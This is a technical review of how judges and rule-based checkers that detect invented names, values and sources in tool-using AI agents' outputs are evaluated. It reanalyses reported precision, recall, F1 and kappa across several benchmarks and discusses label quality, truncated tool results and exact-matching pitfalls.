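- False-positive rate = 36 ÷ 71 = 50.7%
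- Raw agreement = (141 + 35) ÷ 224 = 78.6%

Two raters who flagged traces at these rates would agree on 60.6% of them by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.7857 − 0.6062) ÷ (1 − 0.6062), or 0.456. The EVA-Bench judge reached 0.860 on its pass-or-fail ratings. The Trajel judge found most of the hallucinated traces but also flagged about half of the clean ones.

Badave and colleagues report an F1 of 0.855 for the judge. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it ignores the clean traces that a judge correctly passes. Because 68.3% of the traces contained a hallucination, a judge that flagged everything would have 68.3% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.812. The actual judge scored only 0.043 higher. Its balanced accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.5 for flagging everything. The three classifiers that Badave and colleagues trained on the traces had F1 scores between 0.533 and 0.590,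 lower than flagging everything.

F1 is even less informative for individual models. The judge's highest F1, 0.899, was on the configuration that hallucinated most, in 81.0% of its traces. Flagging every trace would have scored 0.895. On another configuration, with 15 traces, the judge's precision of 80% and recall of 100% mean that it flagged every trace. The judge was most useful on the configuration that hallucinated least, in 52.4% of traces, where its F1 was 0.857 and flagging every trace would have scored 0.688.

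If only 10% of traces contained a hallucination and the judge kept the same error rates, its precision would drop to 17%. A team that knows the two error rates can correct the total number of flags, but the correction does not show which flags are wrong.

The human labels have weaknesses too. Badave and colleagues describe the review as blind, but the file for each trace included the judge's verdict, and reviewers were told to ignore it until they had made their own assessment. Any influence from the verdict would probably have inflated the agreement. Badave and colleagues also compare the judge with one human label per trace, so there is no figure for how well two people would agree. When Patel and colleagues had experts assess 40 tasks from the same benchmark, the experts agreed with a kappa of 0.62 to 0.79, depending on the question. But those experts were assessing whether the agent had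 completed the task, used the right data and returned the expected result, and none of these requires looking for a missing source.

### Results by type

The judge did much worse on referential and logical errors than on the other three types:

| Type | Both found it | Judge only | Reviewer only | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 78 | 26 | 17 | 75.0% | 82.1% | 0.784 | 0.613 |
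| Factual | 50 | 24 | 15 | 67.6% | 76.9% | 0.719 | 0.595 |
| Scope | 32 | 9 | 16 | 78.0% | 66.7% | 0.719 | 0.656 |
| Logical | 4 | 6 | 17 | 40.0% | 19.0% | 0.258 | 0.211 |
| Referential | 3 | 7 | 14 | 30.0% | 17.6% | 0.222 | 0.176 |

(The kappa column covers all 225 traces, the other columns 224.)

The referential figures rest on very few cases. The judge found 3 of 17 referential errors, which gives a 95% interval for recall of about 6% to 41%. Precision is based on ten flags, and its interval is about 11% to 60%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because these intervals assume independent traces and the six configurations answered mostly the same questions. Even so, the gap in recall between referential and procedural errors is too wide to be chance, since the interval for procedural errors is about 73% to 89%.

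The judge still flagged 10 of the 14 traces in which it missed a referential error, because it found some other type of error. In all, it flagged 13 of the 17 traces with a referential error (76%) and 91 of the 95 with a procedural one (96%). Using its flags to send bad traces to a person would therefore have caught most of the referential errors, but its labels would have given that person little help in finding which detail had no source.

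Some of those ten misses may be differences in labeling. If the judge labeled an invented sensor "factual" and the reviewer labeled it "referential", the table counts a referential miss even though both flagged the same error. Badave and colleagues don't publish the paired labels for each error, so the number of such cases is unknown.

Most referential errors were also outside the text a user would read. The reviewers recorded 11 in thoughts, 10 in actions and only 4 in responses. The results therefore apply mostly to checking an agent's thoughts and actions, and give little evidence of how well this judge would check a finished reply.

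### Did the judge see the tool results?

Badave and colleagues attribute the low scores to the reasoning each error type requires. They argue that procedural and factual errors have obvious signs, while referential and logical errors require comparison across steps. But their own description of the error types makes this doubtful. They rank procedural and scope errors as needing the most context, because a judge must know the earlier steps as well as the required workflow or each agent's role. If context were the main difficulty, the judge should have done worst on these two types, but it did much better on them than on referential errors.

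Another possibility is that the judge lacked the evidence. The published prompt has four fields, for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, and none is labeled as observations. Badave and colleagues fill the fields from the trace but don't say whether the thinking field includes what the tools returned.

It is unclear from the published material what the Trajel judge saw. The prompt's definition of a hallucination includes the word "observations", and the judge has to give a location such as "Task 2, Action", which suggests that it saw more than the agent's thoughts. On the other hand, Patel and colleagues used the same four fields in their own judge prompt. They describe that judge as scoring the whole trace, but the experts who checked it received the task, the agent's reasoning and its final answer, and had the same limits on information as the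 judge.

Without the observations, the chiller trace would show the judge that one agent planned to run anomaly detection, another planned to summarise the results, and the final answer reported anomalies, which all looks consistent. With the observations, the trace would also show that step 3 returned nothing. The human reviewers did have the observations, since they were instructed to check whether thoughts, actions and observations fitted together.

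Missing observations would also explain much of the pattern by error type. A judge can find many scope errors, as the prompt defines them, by comparing the response with the question. The expected answer helps with factual and procedural errors, because in this benchmark it often lists the steps and values that a correct response should contain. To find a referential error, the judge has to know what the tools returned. Logical errors don't fit this explanation, because a judge can often find them in the agent's reasoning alone, yet this one found only 4 of 21. Difficulty following a long chain of steps is still a plausible reason it missed the rest.

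The expected answer can mislead a provenance judge. If it said that Chiller 6's water flow had anomalies, the agent's invented finding would match it, and the judge would have a reason to pass the agent's answer.

### Evidence from other judges

A controlled experiment shows that a prompted judge can find references to absent things when it has the observations. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote a script that handled refund requests correctly, then inserted one known error into copies of its traces. In 50 traces, the agent looked up the policy for a product code that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier result. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, received every step with its observations and was told to check each step. It flagged all 50 traces and none of the 100 correct ones. It could not detect the error from the request and reply alone, because these were the same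 as in the correct trace.

So a prompted judge can compare information across steps, at least in traces of six steps. Mohammadi's task was easier than Trajel's in one respect, because looking up an invented code produced a visible error message. The experiment also shows how much labels can distort the score for one type of error. The judge caught all 50 invented codes but classified 35 of them as a wrong choice of tool, so its recall for invented codes would have been at most 30% under Trajel's scoring.

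The judge's results also depend on what it is told to look for. When Mohammadi showed it every step but told it to report only faults that the reply gave a reason to suspect, it flagged 32 of the 50 traces that contained invented codes.

Even a judge that sees everything can miss an invented detail in the reply. In 50 other traces, Mohammadi added one of four false promises to the end of the reply, such as a courier collecting the item "tomorrow morning". The judge that checked every step flagged only 9 of these traces. It caught all 8 with a sentence about a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 with the other three sentences. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it. This failure is closer to King Street than most of Trajel's referential errors are, because the invented detail is in the text that the user reads.

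In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a study of how to evaluate autonomous agents, a judge with the full transcript missed 12 of 27 safety violations. It missed the same 12 after the researchers added the server's complete logs, but a program that applied fixed rules to the logs caught those violations. The result applies only loosely to invented details because it concerns safety rules, but it suggests that missing evidence doesn't fully explain Trajel's misses.

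Two other prompts explicitly tell the judge to compare the answer with the tool results. The prompt in *AgentLTL* (2026) lists each tool with its result and asks whether this trace supports every factual claim in the final answer. A judge using it should fail the chiller answer, since no result supports the claim about anomalies. But like the RankJudge and VAKRA prompts, it has no field for the user's messages. The prompt in *ToolFailBench* (2026) tells the judge to look for values in the answer, such as dates, percentages and identifiers, that the tool did not return. This instruction is better for finding an unsupported street name or time, but it could miss the chiller error, which contains no invented value.

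Rerunning the Trajel judge on the same traces with three revised prompts could distinguish between the explanations. The first would add a labelled field for observations, the second would replace "do not exist" with "absent from the earlier steps", and the third would make both changes. If recall rose only when the judge had the observations, missing evidence would be the likely cause. If recall stayed low with all three, the difficulty of reasoning across steps would be a more convincing explanation.

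### Clean traces that the judge flagged

Badave and colleagues describe several of the judge's recurring mistakes but don't count them. The judge often labelled simple repetition as a hallucination. It sometimes labelled a tool failure as a factual error when the agent was only reporting that the tool had failed. It also had trouble detecting when an agent went beyond the task, and it found errors more reliably in later steps than in earlier ones.

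Differences between the judge's instructions and the reviewers' may account for some of the 36 false positives. The judge's prompt counts stopping early as a procedural hallucination. The reviewers were told to count an agent's failure as a hallucination only if there was clear evidence that it had made something up. An agent that gave up halfway and admitted it could fail under the prompt and pass under the reviewers' rule. The reviewers were also told not to count repetition, which the prompt doesn't mention. The prompt does exempt an agent that correctly reports a limitation, which should have prevented many of the judge's mistakes over tool failures.

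A provenance judge should avoid many of these false positives because it checks only whether names, times and places have a source. If the restaurant's booking tool returns an error and the assistant reports that error, the statement has a source in the record. Giving the time as 7:30 pm three times, or stopping before booking, adds no new name, time or place. Trajel's false-positive rate of 51% is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for a provenance judge.

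## Finding invented values in answers written after a tool call: ToolHACE

Most of Trajel's referential errors were in the agents' thoughts and actions, so it gives little evidence about finished replies. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) tests how well prompted judges and small trained models can find errors in finished replies. Its dataset contains 48,741 dialogues in which an assistant calls a tool, gets a result and writes an answer from it. More than half of the answers contain planted errors.

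The prompted judges caught about nine in ten of the errors that added or changed something, but they also flagged about a third of the clean answers. A small model trained on the dataset did far better on both counts, though part of its advantage may come from the way Ivanov and colleagues made the errors.

### The error classes

The dialogues come from ToolACE, an earlier collection of tool-use conversations. Ivanov and colleagues sort the answers into four types of error and a clean class. The examples here come from their prompts:

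| Class | What the answer does | Example | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer mismatch | gives a different value from the tool's | the tool returned "Gonzaga" and the answer names "Miami" | 1,196 |
| Overgeneration | adds detail or commentary without support | the tool reports sun and 25°C, and the answer adds that this is typical for the region in summer | 2,316 |
| Missing tool | offers something that no available tool can do | an assistant with only a weather tool offers to book a restaurant | 1,521 |
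| Undergeneration | leaves out something the user wanted | the tool returned two events and the answer lists one | 1,321 |
| Clean | stays within the tool result | the answer reports a finished PDF conversion, with every value from the tool | 5,252 |

Each answer has a single label, even if it contains several kinds of error. The dataset also marks the faulty span, except in undergeneration, where there is no text to mark.

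Only answer mismatch and overgeneration directly concern provenance. Adding King Street to an otherwise correct report of the booking would be overgeneration. An offer to order a taxi need not contain an invented name or time, and an omission adds nothing. A judge's average score on ToolHACE therefore also reflects skills other than checking provenance.

### How the errors got into the answers

Ivanov and colleagues create mismatches by changing the tool result and keeping the answer. A language model first lists the fields of the tool result that the answer uses. A model then changes one to three values in the result, preferably in those fields, and keeps each new value plausible and of the same type. In the restaurant example, the result might become "Luigi's, 2026-06-12T20:00" while the reply still gives the original time, 7:30 pm. Ivanov and colleagues also delete fields from some tool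 results, so that a detail in the answer no longer has a source.

A value that has been swapped out can still appear elsewhere in the record. If the user had asked for a table at 7:30, the time in the reply would still match the request, even though the altered booking is for 8 pm. A text search would accept that time, as it would accept "Friday 9 June".

For the other types of error, a model writes a new answer. In an overgeneration, it reports the tool's data correctly but adds one to three sentences of background, tips or comparison. In a missing-tool error, it adds an offer that none of the listed tools could fulfil. The model wraps the added text in tags to mark the exact position of each faulty span. In an undergeneration, it leaves out something the user wanted and lists the omission separately.

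### Scores for prompted and trained judges

Ivanov and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 as judges on the 11,606 test items. Each judge received the tool descriptions, the conversation with its tool calls and results, and the final answer, and had to name the type of error and return the faulty spans. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so stronger judges may do better. They also trained several small models on the other 37,135 items, and the best of these was the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-2B.

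The published table has F1 scores but no false-positive rates. These can be worked out, because each response-level score appears to compare one type of error with the 5,252 clean answers. One weak model flagged almost every answer, and its scores of 31.3, 46.9 and 36.7 are what flagging everything would earn on that basis. Each judge's four response-level scores and the class sizes then give its approximate error rates:

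| Judge | Clean answers flagged | Erroneous answers flagged | Response-level F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 35% | 94% | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, zero-shot | 32% | 89% | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Kimi 2.6, zero-shot | 34% | 96% | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 36% | 94% | 63.8 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, few-shot | 52% | 96% | 55.3 | 63.6 |
| Kimi 2.6, few-shot | 38% | 96% | 63.6 | 67.2 |
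| Qwen3.5-2B, trained | 3% | 98% | 95.4 | 79.0 |

(F1 scores are averages on a scale of 0 to 100. All columns leave out undergeneration.)

The prompted judges' main weakness was false positives. GPT-4o missed only about 6% of the erroneous answers but flagged more than a third of the error-free ones. If only 10% of answers contained an error and these rates stayed the same, about 23% of its flags would be correct.

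A provenance judge might raise fewer false flags. Some of the flags on clean answers may have been for omissions, which a provenance judge doesn't look for. Others may have been for polite closing offers the user didn't ask for, which count as errors under the detection prompt. The published scores don't show how many false flags concerned a name, time or value.

In Ivanov and colleagues' table, adding few-shot examples raised span F1 by 0.3 points for GPT-4o and lowered it by 0.7 for Kimi 2.6 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4-mini. The only large change was at response level, where GPT-5.4-mini lost 9 points. Their text describes nearly the opposite, that few-shot examples sharply reduced span scores for every prompted model and left response-level scores broadly similar.

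GPT-5.4-mini lost those points because, with the examples, it flagged more answers whether or not they had errors. It caught 96% of the errors, up from 89%, but also flagged 52% of the clean answers, up from 32%. Four of the five examples showed an answer with an error, which may have biased the model toward flagging errors. Worked examples can also help, as they did for a judge in a later section.

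### What the span score leaves out

Span F1 covers only erroneous answers whose error type the judge named correctly, so it leaves out missed errors and false flags on clean answers. It also covers different answers for each judge, so the 13-point gap between GPT-4o and the trained model isn't a fair comparison. The trained model was probably scored on more of the hard cases.

Another row of the table shows how misleading this can be. On a test labelled "RU", apparently a Russian version, the response-level score of the trained Qwen3.5-2B fell from 95.4 to 46.6. Its span score fell only from 79.0 to 73.8, because most of the errors it missed did not count towards that score.

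Span boundaries also affect the score. A predicted span counts as correct only if its overlap with the labelled span is more than 75% of all the text the two cover. If the label is "King Street", a judge that marks "on King Street" passes because the two spans share 11 of 14 characters. A judge that marks "Luigi's on King Street" fails because they share only 11 of 22, and it gets one false positive and one false negative even though it found the invented detail.

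This rule penalizes short spans most, because a few extra characters make a large difference. This may be partly why the zero-shot judges scored only 51 to 56 on answer mismatches, where the label covers just the wrong value, but 74 to 78 on missing-tool errors, where it covers at least a sentence. The trained model scored 71.8 on mismatches, also its lowest score among the three error types.

Human annotators also disagree about where spans begin and end. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compared each annotator's spans with the majority view of the others on 154 English answers from another dataset. The average F1 was 0.29 when spans had to match exactly and 0.65 when partial overlap earned credit. It is simpler to ask a provenance judge which entities are ungrounded and count those, so that an extra word in a span, such as "on", doesn't change the result.

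### How far to trust the labels

Three model judges filtered the test set. This removes planted errors that didn't work, such as a changed value that the answer never mentioned. It may also remove good test cases, because an error that is hard for a language model to recognise is more likely to fail the filter. The remaining errors would then be easier to detect than those in the original set, and the recall of about 90% or more would overstate detection performance.

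Ten people then reviewed 500 labelled items and accepted between 90% and 97% of the labels, depending on the class. If the items were spread evenly over five classes, the 95% interval for the lowest figure would run from about 83% to 94%.

Reviewers saw the labels, much as the EVA-Bench linguists saw the candidate judges' outputs, and checking a label is easier than finding an error without one. To reject a clean label, a reviewer has to check every value in the answer and can easily miss one. The review is therefore better evidence that the planted errors are real than that the clean answers are free of errors. If some clean answers do contain natural errors, the prompted judges were right to flag those, and their true false-positive rate is lower than a third.

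An experiment on a different task shows how strongly suggested labels can influence people. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in conversations about health and local politics, and showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Labeling themes leaves much more room for opinion than checking whether a tool returned "Gonzaga", so the effect on ToolHACE is probably smaller.

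Other teams that plant errors face the same problem. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people check 100 items from each part of their dataset, which draws partly on ToolACE. They say this verifies known labels and doesn't measure how well people would find the errors unaided. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) went further with their 2,038 test items on computer code. A model flagged doubtful labels, reviewers judged those again without seeing the original verdict, and the researchers settled the remaining disputes. They tightened 235 span boundaries and reclassified 5 answers from faulty to clean.

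### Two meanings of "missing tool"

In the paper, Ivanov and colleagues define a missing-tool error as a reference to a capability that the assistant doesn't have. The prompt for the judges uses a broader definition that includes unrequested offers and "fabricated concrete facts" such as names, amounts and dates that the tool result doesn't support.

Under the broader definition, a judge should label King Street "missing tool". Its label in the dataset would be "overgeneration", because overgenerations are created with a prompt for plausible but unsupported details. The judge's answer would then not count toward the span score, even if the judge had marked the right words.

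This makes the results by type hard to interpret, though it doesn't explain the prompted judges' low response-level scores, which appear to depend only on whether the judge flagged the answer. Strong span scores on missing-tool errors show that the judges could mark an unwanted offer, usually at the end of the answer, but not that they could find an invented name or date, even though the prompt lists both as missing-tool errors.

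A developer who wants to measure provenance could avoid the problem by giving invented entities their own class. The judge would then label an unsupported street name the same way whether it appeared in a correction, an aside or an offer.

### Why the trained model did so well

A model trained on ToolHACE can learn the dataset's conventions from thousands of examples, including which details count as overgeneration and which closing sentences are labeled clean. A prompted judge has only its instructions. Learning the conventions helps if a team wants exactly those labels, but it doesn't make the model better at tracing a value to its source.

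The trained model can also learn to recognise how the errors were written. For three of the four error types, a prompted model wrote the faulty answers, so their style may differ from that of the clean ones. The prompt for missing-tool errors includes an example that begins "Would you like me to", and many of the resulting offers probably sound like it. Ivanov and colleagues discuss this phrase and answer length as possible shortcuts, and acknowledge that other traces of the method may remain.

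The results of another trained detector, built on the small model Llama-3.2-1B, fit this explanation. It scored 91.2 at response level but only 31.2 on spans. On answer mismatches, the scores were 86.0 and 14.4. It usually detected that an answer was faulty but could not locate the fault. The strict rule on boundaries may account for some of the difference.

However, style can't explain all of the results. In an answer mismatch, Ivanov and colleagues alter the tool result and leave the answer unchanged, so the answer's wording contains no sign of the error. The trained Qwen3.5-2B still caught about 96% of these errors, so it must have compared the answer with the tool result, unless the altered results had flaws that revealed the change.

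Planting errors isn't enough to produce the lead either. Ivanov and colleagues applied the same procedure to Glaive, another collection of tool-use dialogues, and trained the same Qwen model on the 45,584 resulting items. On the ToolHACE test set, this version scored 47.3 on spans and 56.0 at response level, well below all three zero-shot judges. This may be partly because only 14% of the Glaive items were clean, compared with 44% in ToolHACE. But the result suggests that a detector trained on one set of tools and conversations may do poorly on another, even when the errors are of the same kind.

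Studies of other planted errors give mixed evidence on whether such training carries over to real ones:

- Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 5,000 pairs of clean and altered texts. Both improved on the researchers' own test set. On outside tests, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on agents. Across 14 models, though, scores on the planted errors correlated strongly with scores on natural ones, so planted errors can still be useful for ranking judges.
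- Kovács and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on planted errors and natural ones together. On answers about tool output, where the errors were planted, its span F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the prompted model gpt-oss-120b. These scores count overlapping characters, so they aren't comparable with ToolHACE's.
- *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector that learned only from errors planted in reviews of scientific papers. In 1,161 real reviews from a different conference, it found all 20 genuine errors, but with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a separate review, that makes about 250 false flags, and only 7% of its flags were right.

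Ivanov and colleagues could test how much the trained model relies on style by training the same model on the answers alone, without the tool results. That model could not check any values, so any score above chance would have to come from the wording. *PARALLAX* (2026) uses this kind of text-only control for detectors that read a model's internal signals, and treats a high score as a sign that the results come from surface differences.

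### Real answers and shortened tool results

To compare the planted errors with natural ones, Ivanov and colleagues had small models write new answers to 2,500 ToolACE dialogues. DeepSeek-v4-Flash and GLM-4.7 judged these answers. GPT-4o then judged every answer that both had flagged and 15% of those on which they disagreed. This produced 2,155 answers labelled as containing an error.

The judges received at most the first 500 characters of the user's query and the first 2,500 characters each of the tool output and the answer. Ivanov and colleagues told them to treat any factual content without support in the tool output as a hallucination, and gave them no label for cases they couldn't check.

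Suppose a tool returns 30 restaurants, with 150 characters for each. The judge receives only the first 2,500 characters, which contain 16 complete entries. If Luigi's is the twentieth, its name, address and opening hours are all missing. A judge that followed its instructions would flag all three as invented, even if the assistant had copied them correctly. GPT-4o couldn't correct the mistake, because it received the same shortened text.

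The judges also didn't receive the system instructions, the earlier turns or the tool calls, so details from those could look ungrounded too.

Shortening the answer causes different errors. The judge can't find an invented detail after the first 2,500 characters, and it may mark the answer as incomplete when the missing part was cut off. Undergeneration was the most common error in the natural answers, at 32.7%, and some of those cases could be long answers that the judges received only in part.

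None of this affects the scores on the 11,606 test items, which have a separate prompt and labels, but it weakens the evidence that the planted errors resemble natural ones. Ivanov and colleagues find the two distributions closely aligned, with missing-tool errors making up 32.2% of the planted errors and 23.3% of the natural ones. But the two percentages measure different things, because the prompt for the natural answers defines a missing-tool error as any added factual content that the tool result doesn't support, and doesn't mention offers. The planted figures also don't match the dataset's own class sizes, which put missing-tool errors at 24% rather than 32.2%, and answer mismatches at 19% rather than 10.6%.

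Kovács and colleagues found the same problem with shortened records in code. A correct answer often mentions a function defined in a file that the judge hasn't received, so the name looks invented. They added the missing definitions and documentation for external libraries. Even so, in a small follow-up test, a prompted judge treated the cut in the context as evidence that a name was fabricated.

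The size of the effect in ToolHACE depends on how many tool results run past 2,500 characters, which anyone could count in the published data. A developer can avoid most of the effect by giving the judge the full tool result whenever it fits. If the result must be shortened, the developer should mark the cut and give the judge a label for details it can't check. A program can then search the full result for those details before anyone treats them as invented.

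## Exact matching before or instead of a judge

A program can search an entire tool result for a name or number in a fraction of a second, and it gives the same result every time. If a response may use only values that a tool returned in a fixed form, the program can replace the judge. Otherwise, it can handle the easy cases and leave the rest to a judge.

An exact match doesn't prove that a detail is grounded, as "9 June" in the restaurant example showed. A detail with no match may still be grounded, because the assistant may have derived the value, rounded it or used another name.

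### An allowed list for names and numbers

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested a program of this kind on a system that recommends credit cards. An optimiser picks the best one to three cards for a customer's spending, and a language model explains the choice. For each claim, the model has to declare the type of claim and list the evidence, entities and numbers it used. The program then runs four checks, or gates, on these declarations:

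| Gate | A claim passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | every cited identifier exists in the optimiser's output | an invented identifier |
| Entities | every declared name is on the allowed list | "amex-gold", when that card isn't on the list |
| Numbers | every declared number matches an allowed string exactly | "4", for 4% cashback, when the list has no 4 |
| Claim type | the claim cites the required kind of evidence | a comparison of cards that cites only a record about fees |

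The allowed lists contain the entities and numbers in the optimiser's output, plus the integers 0 to 3. Customers see only the claims that pass all four gates. Checking a typical set of 14 claims takes about 9 microseconds. A claim can fail the fourth gate even if all its names and numbers have a source, so that gate isn't a provenance check.

In the paired test, three models each explained 150 recommendations twice. One prompt contained the full evidence and the allowed lists. The other contained only the goal, the chosen cards and a few totals. The models then had one chance to repair any claims that failed. The percentages below are shares of all claims after that repair, worked out from Gupta's counts:

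| Model | Entity failures, with evidence | Entity failures, without | Number failures, with evidence | Number failures, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 4% | 10% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2% | 49% | 6% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 6% | 0.1% | 25% |

All three models failed the number gate far more often without the evidence, as expected if the gate works. But the prompt without evidence also lacked the lists of permitted strings, so some failures may be correct values in a different format. Gupta gives the example of a model that writes "Amex Blue Cash" where the optimiser has "amex-bcp".

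The overall rejection rates are much higher, but they mostly reflect the fourth gate. Before repair, 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Sonnet's failed at least one gate, even with the evidence. All 841 of Sonnet's claims that failed after repair cited the wrong kind of evidence, and only one also had a number that wasn't on the list.

### Where people disagreed with the program

To check the first three gates, Gupta gave three people 25 claims, of which the program had passed 10 and rejected 15. They judged whether each claim mentioned only entities and numbers from the evidence. Their majority verdict matched the program's on 12 of 24 claims, with a kappa of 0.02, which is chance level. The three people agreed moderately with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48.

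The program rejected four claims that all three people accepted, mainly because of trailing zeros. One claim correctly gave two amounts as $2400.00 and $6000.00, but the model had declared the second as "6000.0" and the allowed list had "6000.00". Converting both strings to numbers before comparing them would prevent this false positive.

In a fifth case, the program passed a claim that all three people rejected. The text mentioned "general purchases", which wasn't on the list, but the model had declared no entities, so the program had nothing to check. King Street would also pass if the assistant didn't declare it. A provenance check should therefore extract the entities from the response itself.

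Gupta attributes most of the gap between people and program to these five claims, but they are fewer than half of the 12 disagreements.

Two other weaknesses don't show up in this comparison. The raters had instructions not to do arithmetic and to reject a sum unless it appeared in the evidence, so the study can't measure how often the program wrongly rejects derived numbers. The program would reject nearly all of them, whereas the EVA-Bench judge exempts computed values. The number gate also doesn't check what a number refers to. An allowed list typically has 80 to 110 numbers, and one card's fee would pass if the model attributed it to another card.

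Gupta argues for using a program because GPT-4o was a poor judge of the same explanations. When asked which of two explanations was more useful, GPT-4o chose the first in 83% of calls, and on average it preferred the explanations written without the evidence. But GPT-4o didn't receive the evidence either, so this result doesn't test a judge that compares a response with its record.

### Normalising values before matching them

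The program in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* avoids several of these errors. It extracts temperatures, prices, dates, times and names from the agent's answer and looks for them in the question and the results of the correct tool calls. It converts dates and times to a standard form before comparing them. It also accepts unit conversions, differences of up to one degree, and the mean, minimum, maximum or range of listed values.

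These rules had a modest effect. The program scored 46.8% of the agents' runs as correct with all the rules, 44.1% without the conversion of times, and 45.0% without the averages and other derived values. Most of the extra failures were probably false positives.

Three people had also rated some of the runs. The program could check 85 of these, and it disagreed with the majority rating on 18 (kappa 0.53). The tool results supported the program in 16 of the 18 cases and the raters in none. The other two were ambiguous, including one where an event was titled "All Hands Meeting" instead of "All Hands". The raters had received only a description of each task, not the tool results, so they couldn't have known which values had a source. Low agreement with raters who haven't seen the tool results doesn't show that a checker is wrong.

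Programs and judges rarely disagree when answers are short and have a fixed form. In *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, a program that normalised answers such as confirmation codes and product counts agreed with a language-model judge 99.87% of the time.

### A judge that accepts "tomorrow" as a calendar date

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* excludes 25 tasks with relative dates such as "tomorrow". A prompted judge can in principle handle these. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) used a prompted judge to help label invented arguments in tool calls. An argument is a value the agent passes to a tool, such as a destination or a date. They count an argument as grounded only if the user supplied it, directly or by implication.

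They label each tool call in three steps:

1. A language model plays the user and keeps track of which arguments it has revealed. If it has said only "I want to fly to Sydney", it has given the destination but not the departure city or date. A program flags any argument that the agent fills in too early.
2. A string search clears a flagged argument if its exact value appears anywhere in the user's messages.
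3. A prompted judge, Qwen3.5-122B, decides the remaining cases. Its instructions accept implied values and give the example of a user who says "tomorrow" and an agent that writes "2024-05-16".

The published judge prompt has fields for the conversation and the tool call, but not for the current date or tool results. Unless the current date comes up in the conversation, the judge can check that the user specified a day but not whether 16 May is the right one. It would probably accept 17 May too, which would be a false negative. Without the tool results, a booking number from an earlier tool call could look invented.

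Vijayvargiya and Lokesh report that the initial labels agreed with human evaluation 89% of the time. They don't give the number of items, a kappa or a separate figure for the judge, so its accuracy on dates is unknown. One annotator checked and corrected the test set labels, but nobody checked the training labels.

They also measured how well a string search would work alone. In their two test sets, 73% and 81% of the grounded values appeared in the user's messages, but so did 51% and 57% of the invented ones. Agents often build an invented argument from unrelated parts of the conversation. A search that flagged every value missing from the user's messages would therefore catch 49% and 43% of the invented values and wrongly flag 27% and 19% of the grounded ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.61 and 0.62.

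This makes the second labelling step risky, because about half of the invented values would pass a search of the user's messages and would never reach the judge. Using a match as evidence for the judge would be safer than using it as a reason to skip the judge.

### Dates, rounding, other names and airport codes

In the cases below, a program tends to flag values that the assistant has correctly changed, while a judge tends to accept changes that the record doesn't support.

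| Case | Record | Response | Likely error of exact matching | Likely error of a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative date | "tomorrow", with today as 9 June | 10 June | flags the correct date | passes a wrong date if it doesn't know today's |
| Time zone | 18:30 UTC, for a table in London | 7:30 pm | flags the correct local time | passes or flags either time if it overlooks the zone |
| Rounding | 7.76 | 7.8 | flags a fair rounding | passes a rounding that matters, as in a price |
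| Alias | "amex-bcp" | "Amex Blue Cash" | flags the same card under another name | passes a similar name for a different card |
| Code to city | "JFK" | New York | flags a standard mapping | few errors likely |
| City to code | "New York" | JFK | few errors, since the user didn't choose an airport | passes the agent's guess |

A program can resolve many relative dates if it has today's date, since "tomorrow" always means one day later. Phrases such as "next Friday" are harder because people use them in different ways. The judge could identify the phrase that a date came from and leave the calculation to a program.

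Values that combine several details, such as a date and time, need to be split before matching. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh describe users who say "2 PM" when the tool requires a full date and time. The agent keeps the time and invents the date, and their trained detector sometimes misses the error because the time came from the user.

Normalisation can introduce errors with time zones. Suppose the tool returns 18:30 UTC for a June booking at a London restaurant, and the assistant writes "6:30 pm". The booking is for 7:30 pm local time, but a program that only converts between 12-hour and 24-hour times will pass the response. The program needs to convert both times to the same time zone before comparing them, which requires the restaurant's time zone.

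*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which tested tool use in Polish, found that rounding affected 14 of 96 recorded arithmetic failures. In such cases, a model rounded an intermediate result and slightly missed an expected answer such as 7.76. The fix was to choose test values that rounding couldn't change. A developer checking live responses can't choose the values, so they have to set a tolerance for each type of value. A tolerance of one degree is reasonable for a temperature, but a tolerance of one for party size would accept a table for five when the user asked for four.

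*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) illustrates aliases with the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which might appear as "the FBI" or "F.B.I.". It describes judges as reliable at recognising such names but doesn't measure this. Looser matching can catch some aliases, but like the early name-matching rule, it can also accept a different name.

A lookup table can confirm the city from an airport code, but it can't always confirm the code from the city. JFK is in New York, but New York has more than one airport, so a user who says "New York" hasn't specified JFK. A judge that treats the two as equivalent will miss that the agent chose the airport.

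### Agents that name their own sources

Matching is easier if the agent says where each statement came from. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained an agent to do this while answering questions about images with tools such as text recognition, web search and a calculator. For each sentence, the agent names the tool call, copies the supporting text from its output and states how the two are related. Their dataset has 36,431 of these source records:

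| Relation | Share | What a program can confirm | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
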